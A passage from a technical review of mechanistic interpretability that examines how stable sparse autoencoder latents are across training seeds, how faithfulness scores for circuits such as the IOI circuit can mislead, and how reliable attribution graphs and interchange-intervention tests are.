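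### Different seeds, different latents

If good reconstruction under sparsity identified the model's features, training twice on the same data should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Identical dictionaries can list their latents in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of latents. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

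SAEs with about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have known that the first latent could exist.

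Stability also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents were shared in smaller SAEs trained with the penalty on GPT-2. But on the artificial data, TopK was by far the best at finding the true features. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a method could find the same wrong dictionary every time, for instance because absorption always lowers the loss.

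The disagreement between seeds looks less serious in light of the results Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that, across many models and kinds of SAE, the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents have little effect individually, and most respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Paulo and Belrose had also found that the least frequently active latents were the ones no other SAE shared.

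Gerasimov and colleagues explain part of the instability with an artificial example in which a feature occupies several dimensions instead of one. A concept might, for instance, point anywhere in a plane, as a compass needle can. One SAE might cover the plane with latents for north, east, south and west, and another with latents for the four directions in between. Both sets describe the same plane, and neither is more correct. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore recover the same group of dimensions without having any of its latents in common.

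Comparisons between SAEs can also exaggerate their differences. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it is most active, and that token can differ between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights with slightly different settings, and found that between any two of them, only about 14% of latents were most active at the same token. On Gemma-2-2B, when Noël measured all six at the same tokens, the differences in how much each latent mattered almost disappeared.

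The remaining instability is a problem for some uses of an SAE but not others. A person who finds a latent for some kind of deception can test that latent directly, and it doesn't matter if another seed would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose mention a more ambitious hope of listing all of a model's features and using the list to check that the model will never lie. A single SAE is clearly not enough for that, because its list may lack thousands of latents that another seed would have found. Rare latents, which might well include those for unusual dangers, vary most between seeds.

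## Circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour

Unlike SAE latents, which are candidates for what a model represents, a circuit is a proposal about how the model does something. A high faithfulness score means that the circuit can produce the behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model, but the full model may produce it in a different way.

### The circuit for naming a recipient

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small and found 26 attention heads that together carry out this task in three steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to steer later heads' attention away from John. The last group,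 the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. The circuit's average difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it kept 87% of it. (This simpler version of faithfulness divides the circuit's result by the model's, without subtracting the result of ablating everything.)

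The 26 heads achieved this with all the MLP layers left in place. Wang and colleagues found that the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The 87% is therefore evidence about which attention heads matter when the MLP layers are intact.

### Completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over (a case of self-repair). A circuit could therefore omit heads that the model can use and still have a high faithfulness score. The researchers added two tests to catch this kind of mistake.

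They call the first one completeness, though it has nothing to do with attributions that add up to an output. The idea is that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit $C$, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $M$ is the full model and $F$ is the average logit difference. In the earlier example of two pathways that each suffice, a circuit with only one pathway is perfectly faithful but fails this test. If $K$ is that pathway, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still works.

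A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. A search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original difference. So removing certain sets of heads affects the circuit and the model very differently. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain them.

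A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its average came within 0.1 logits of the model's, so it beats the fuller circuit on faithfulness. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, which is a good argument for testing completeness as well. However, the search for the worst subset found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

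The other test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this head would change the result. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This standard is easy to meet, especially since they could choose a different set for each head.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the right name by noticing which one is repeated, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John gave 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Still, their account of the mechanism correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs, which a faithfulness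 score on the original sentences can't show.

### Errors that cancel in an average

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit gives 1 on the first and 7 on the second. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 100%. But its logit difference is a quarter of the model's on the first prompt and nearly double the model's on the second.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

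Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think such extreme scores are mostly harmless. If the model's difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the score is 10,100%, although the circuit is off by only 1. They examined circuits for three tasks in two small models and found that the model's difference was usually close to zero on the prompts with the worst scores. Before division by the model's difference, the errors on these prompts tended to be smaller than on others.

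Division by nearly zero probably explains the outliers, but it explains the spread among ordinary prompts less well. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the IOI sentences, and the average difference is 3.56, so few of the scores can have a denominator near zero. The errors in the example with 1 and 7 don't depend on a small denominator either.

The score also depends on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. When Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt and then averaged, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher. For example, if the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the separate scores of 75% and 300% gives 187.5%. Neither result measures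 how far the circuit was from the model on each prompt.

### The ablation is part of the question

Miller and colleagues also kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied how they ablated the rest of the model. Ablating individual connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though for connections the difference wasn't statistically significant. Scores were also lower when they ablated at every token position instead of following the positions that the circuit specifies. Averaging over more sentences gave a higher score.

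The IOI circuit specifies both connections and token positions, so Miller and colleagues think ablating connections at specific positions fits the hypothesis best. The median score under that test was well over 100%. A score of 87% suggests that the circuit leaves out a few helpful parts, but a score well above 100% suggests that the parts it leaves out reduce the preference. If Wang and colleagues had used this test, they might have looked for different parts.

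Some of this dependence is reasonable, because different ablations test different claims. Setting a head's output to zero removes all its information, including what is the same for every sentence, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average preserves that shared information. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest using zero ablation to find how the model comes to output a name, and average values to find how it selects which name.

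Miller and colleagues demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings are known. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which doesn't vary between inputs. Replacing this signal with its value from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can do without the connection, but replacing it with zero breaks the calculation. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods that rely, exactly or approximately, on values from other inputs, but had scored them against the connections that matter when signals are replaced with zero. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the connections that matter when signals are replaced with values from other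 inputs, all three were perfect.

A faithfulness score therefore needs a description of what the ablation removed and what it left in place. Differences in scores are not legitimate if they come only from how many sentences were averaged or whether averaging came before division, because those choices don't change the question being asked about the model.

### Many circuits and many readings

Even when the ablation method is held constant, many explanations can fit a behaviour perfectly. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands for a tiny network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR without error.

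Finding a circuit does not show what its neurons compute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when only one is 1, and 1.3 when both are. The neuron appears to compute OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if the threshold is 1. A circuit for XOR could use either gate, because XOR equals "A or B, but not both" and also "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues listed every way to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that was consistent with the activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swap the labels 0 and 1. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median total from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation.

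XOR has only four different inputs, so matching its outputs is an easy test. A more complex behaviour should rule out more circuits, and Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline stopped being significant after four gates. A larger network can still have many matching circuits. The researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

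Mahale tried thousands of combinations of settings on the IOI task, and the results show how much the conclusions can vary, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. The EU's AI Act motivated the work, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale argues that such evidence is of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would file something different.

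Mahale set the plan in advance and varied seven choices in combination, including the search method, the ablation and the score. The same program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour occurs mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many parts it involves. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. Using the same score throughout reduced this to 59.4%, but using the same random sample of prompts hardly reduced it, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from analysts' decisions.

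Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers matter most. The figure was 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the search methods do better than chance, though by less than one might hope. Over half of Mahale's 15,840 combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold, and about half of the circuits that did meet it came from one of the four scores. A different set of choices could change these percentages considerably.

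### Faithful to two mechanisms at once

A high score can also hide the fact that a circuit contains more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. One was addition, and the other required the model to read which object is in which box and then name the object in one of them.

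| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the first two circuits worked on the other's task, so the model presumably handles the tasks differently. The circuit from the mixed prompts did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, and was largely a combination of the two. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed prompts and the scores could easily have described it as a single mechanism.

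Even examples of a single task may rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other. It did in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In a Qwen model, a circuit for questions about the first object on a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

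The count of 43 may overstate the problem. Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the loss exceeded the noise in their measurements, so some failures may be minor. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, it may contain the other circuit plus some extra parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

Results also depend on the task. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions. Makou and colleagues studied the same kind of task, which may explain why they found different circuits largely interchangeable.

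Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers all of it. They hoped that models OpenAI researchers had trained to use few connections would reuse one circuit for every template, but those models still used different ones.

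Researchers can respond by making narrower claims. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups only as hypotheses about different mechanisms. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means giving up on a general explanation of how a model does a task.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

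Even if faithfulness can't identify the right mechanism, it might still help researchers choose the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit could do better just by including more of the model.

They measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ:

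$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_S)\big]$$

Here $p_S$ is the circuit's output when some ablation replaces all signals from outside it. Their yardstick for the better circuit, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, with outside signals always taken from other prompts. (For one task, completing a range of years, they counted any later year as correct.) A pair is misranked if the circuit $B$ with the better $Q$ has the lower faithfulness:

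$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

For each of four tasks in pretrained models, Geng and colleagues first used a program to replace between one part and 75% of the parts in the published circuit with parts from outside it. They then used four automatic methods to find circuits for the same tasks. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, ACDC ablates connections one after another, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs. The number in brackets is how many percentage points lower $Q$ was, on average, for the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

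| Circuits compared | Values from other prompts | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Edited, Greater-Than (years) | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Edited, Docstring (Python documentation) | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
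| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

On Greater-Than with zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse than chance, and the wrong choices lost 25 points on average. This is strong evidence against using zero ablation to compare circuits on that task.

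For automatic methods, ablating with values from other prompts gave misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4%. These rates are less alarming because the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 points on average. Geng and colleagues measured $Q$ on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values for each, so where each prompt has one answer, a point is 3 answers out of 300. Many of these circuits may be equally good, in which case their order is partly due to chance. Among the edited circuits, the gap was at least 5 points in 333 of 2,879 misrankings with the same kind of ablation, and in 10,607 of 16,234 when activations were replaced with zeros.

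Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the ablation. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the parts compute. The replacements may disrupt one circuit less than another, even if the first reproduces the model's answers less well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the automatic methods. In each pair, the circuits differed by at least half a point of $Q$, and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. They then restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, doing the same for both circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the higher score on both the original prompts and the new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring the signals into about 5% of the eligible parts was enough.

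The experiment allowed up to 50 random attempts for each pair, so some reversals may have been lucky, although they also had to work on new prompts, which limits this. Restored signals can also carry information that neither circuit would compute on its own. The results are good evidence that the ranking depended on the replaced signals, but weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

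$Q$ has the same weakness, because it also measures behaviour under ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match all the model's answers without being the mechanism. For example, their study included ten models in which other researchers had planted a known mechanism. On nine of them, circuits found by EAP-IG matched the model's answers more often on average than the planted mechanism did, and on the tenth both matched perfectly.

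The faithfulness score can be right even when it misranks two circuits. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, for a KL divergence of 0.0008, and another gives 90% and 10%, for a divergence of 0.49. The second circuit has the better $Q$ because it gets the answer right, but the first is much closer to the model's output. Two other scores, based on differences between the right and wrong answers, misranked about as many pairs as KL divergence did, 16% to 18% of those from automatic methods in pretrained models.

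### Two scores instead of one

Researchers have responded to these problems with stricter tests. Mueller and colleagues argue that people use the word faithfulness for two different goals. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task. Others want every part that affects the result, including those that make it worse. MIB, their benchmark, has a score for each goal. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections, the scores are

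$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

For CPR (circuit performance ratio), higher is better, and for CMD (circuit–model distance), 0 is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at half of the sizes and 0.5 at the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. Using many sizes also stops anyone from picking the one size where a method does well. But if the faithfulness $f$ is computed from averages over prompts, a circuit that gives 1 and 7 on two prompts where the model gives 4 and 4 still has a faithfulness of 1, so the mismatch doesn't affect either score.

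### Comparing circuits with chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
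- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, failed all three tests.

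The equivalence test can be both too strict and too lenient. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, however small the difference. The circuit that gives 1 and 7 passes because it does worse than the model on one prompt and better on the other. Failing equivalence therefore doesn't mean that the IOI circuit is badly wrong, especially since Wang and colleagues had already reported that it recovers only 87% of the model's preference. Its failure on independence is more informative because it shows that the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task.

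Shi and colleagues also use an easier test, which checks whether a circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits. Users can make the test harder by changing how they sample the random circuits. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits are far from random, but that some contain many unnecessary parts. For two circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they matched the model.

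### Planted circuits

The most direct way to test whether a faithful circuit is the model's actual mechanism is to use a model whose mechanism is known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than an older method that learns which parts to keep, and about as well as EAP-IG.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model with a planted IOI circuit. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the planted circuit's connections above the others. The table compares these scores with how well the circuits found by the same methods reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour on the IOI task.

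| Method | CMD in GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, values from other prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The method with the best behavioural score in GPT-2 did worse than random at finding the planted circuit. EAP with average values reproduced behaviour much less well than most other methods but came second at finding the circuit. The two columns come from different models, so they don't prove that reproducing behaviour conflicts with finding the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues also had to test separate ablation on fewer examples because it is slow. But the methods' behavioural scores in one model are a poor guide to whether they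 find the right connections in another.

When Geng and colleagues used the models from *InterpBench*, which have planted circuits, copying the listed connections sometimes left out signals that the planted mechanism needs. For one mechanism with 30 listed connections, they had to keep 587 to reproduce what it computes. Even when researchers know which parts of a model carry out the computation, the correct list of connections depends on how they represent the model.

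Success on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary models, either. *InterpBench* describes its models as a minimum test, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on large language models. Geng and colleagues found that, with values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs of automatically found circuits in the models with planted mechanisms and 18.0% in pretrained models.

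## Whether causal tests certify more

Ablating everything outside a circuit is an intervention on the model, but circuit researchers usually check only its effect on the final output. A more demanding test is to change one value inside the model and check whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens. Attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another, make many such predictions.

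### A substitute that matches on one prompt

The best-known version is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It starts by training a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its input. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

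Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.)

That is too inaccurate for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale at their values from the original run, and add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. With these corrections, every activation and logit matches the original exactly, however good or bad the latents are. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on that input, because the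 error terms are specific to it.

Freezing these parts makes the influence of one latent on another linear. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to latent $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The contributions from latents, input tokens and error terms, plus any constants, add up to $t$'s value before its activation function. Each latent in the graph therefore has its own accounting identity. The error terms appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

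### How much runs through error nodes

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each contribution and rescale the contributions entering each node to sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the input tokens through latents alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

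Suppose a token influences the output through a chain of three latents, and each latent and the output get 10% of their input from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, because errors enter at all four steps.

On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer version probably scores higher because its paths are shorter, so errors have fewer chances to enter. But a short path may skip steps that the model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activated one another, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into its first layer. If the model does amplify the concept step by step, the higher-scoring graph describes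 the model less accurately.

The error nodes do reveal some failures. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

However, freezing attention doesn't add to a graph's measured error. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed this to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. That step depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the method takes as given. A graph could have perfect scores and still leave out the most important part of the computation.

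### Testing the graph on the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model. To test whether it also describes the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later latents changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. This compares only the sizes of the effects, not their direction.

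They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are less reliable for effects many layers later.

Some of these tests can hardly fail. When attention is frozen, the same weights determine both an arrow in the graph and the direct effect of changing a latent. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If latent A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the real test is the effect on C.

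Their addition example includes such indirect effects. The graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed latents for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which fits separate pathways, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed latents for numbers ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although by the same reasoning 6 + 6 should give 92. The results support separate pathways better than they support any exact account of the last digit.

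The experiments also let the researchers search for a confirming result. They often set latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did too little. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1, an image generator. They ablated latents in the original model because the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. Graphs for latents in the part of the model that processes text traced 84% of the explained quantity to other latents, compared with 46% for the part that processes the image. But the text graphs predicted the ranking of ablation effects less accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 against 0.68. The gap was much smaller for ordinary correlation (0.74 against 0.77), which depends more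 on the strongest effects. These results give little reason to use the share traced to other latents as a substitute for predictive accuracy, though they don't show that tracing more makes predictions worse.

### When the error terms move

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a different problem in graphs that connect SAEs at neighbouring layers. Researchers usually build these graphs on the assumption that an intervention leaves the same latents active. Li's main example used TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M that keep only the 16 largest latents at each position. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 84% of cases.

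Li therefore tried a second method, which predicts how the intervention changes every latent's score and then selects the top 16 again. Li also inserted both sets of predictions into the model to see how well they predicted its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Li added this output test after the main results but fixed its design before seeing its outcome.

| Prediction | Median error for the next layer's latents, relative to the true change | Average error for the output, in logits |
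|---|---|---|
| Same latents stay active | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Select the top latents again | 0.121 | 0.285 |
| Nothing changes | 1 | 0.237 |

The method that was much better at predicting the latents was worse at predicting the output than a baseline that assumes no change. When a latent enters or leaves the top 16, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the model's activation does. In the real model, the reconstruction error moves the other way and cancels the excess. Li's output test kept the error at its old value, so the excess wasn't cancelled. An error term that balances the equation on the original input can't be treated as constant after an intervention.

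The result for outputs comes from one task and one pair of SAEs. The problem depends on the kind of SAE. With ReLU SAEs, whose latents switch on gradually, the usual graph's error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders switch latents on abruptly at a threshold, so they may share some of the problem, but Li didn't test them.

Researchers can also compare a graph with a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and traced how the model completes a range of years. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year. Many of the transcoder's latents were clearly relevant, but one of the most influential favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that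 began in 90. Goodfire measured each latent separately, so the latents might still produce the right comparison together. It also chose them using a single prompt and didn't test them by intervention.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Researchers can also start with a proposed algorithm and test whether the network implements it. In this approach, called causal abstraction, they try to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

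In a simple task with four items, the answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches ($L$) and whether the right pair matches ($R$), then checks whether $L = R$. For the items A, A, B, C, $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, $L$ is false. If we copy this value of $L$ into the calculation for A, A, B, C, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes".

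An interchange intervention does the same in the network. Researchers run the network on both inputs, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds $L$ from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A network could answer every ordinary question correctly and still fail this test, for instance because it never computes $L$.

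The part that holds $L$ is often not a neat set of neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns an alignment map $\phi$, which is a reversible transformation of the activation. It swaps some of the transformed coordinates and then converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_L(h_{\text{second}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{first}})\big)$$

Here $\phi_L$ gives the coordinates assigned to $L$, and $\phi_{\text{rest}}$ gives the others. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers measure IIA on new inputs, but training has already optimised $\phi$ for this kind of test.

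### A map that can match anything

How much a high IIA shows depends on what $\phi$ is allowed to do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, some $\phi$ will match a network to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with finite texts.
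- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map could exist because different inputs produce different activations, so an activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can compute $L$ from the activation and store the value in the chosen coordinates, even if the network never computed $L$. After a swap, the reverse map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and return an activation that makes the network produce it, so researchers credit the network with computation done by the map.

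Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps had much lower IIA at the third layer of a small trained network than at earlier layers, which might suggest that $L$ and $R$ are no longer stored separately there. But with a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer.

They also tried networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. A small network with random weights reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the IOI task, the proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. Randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tested reached 100% IIA. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training.

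Training didn't always succeed, though. For an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else from there, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it is of practical size.

### What justifies a linear map

Allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do, makes the test informative again, because a random network no longer passes. On the IOI task, IIA with linear maps roughly followed Pythia-410M's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

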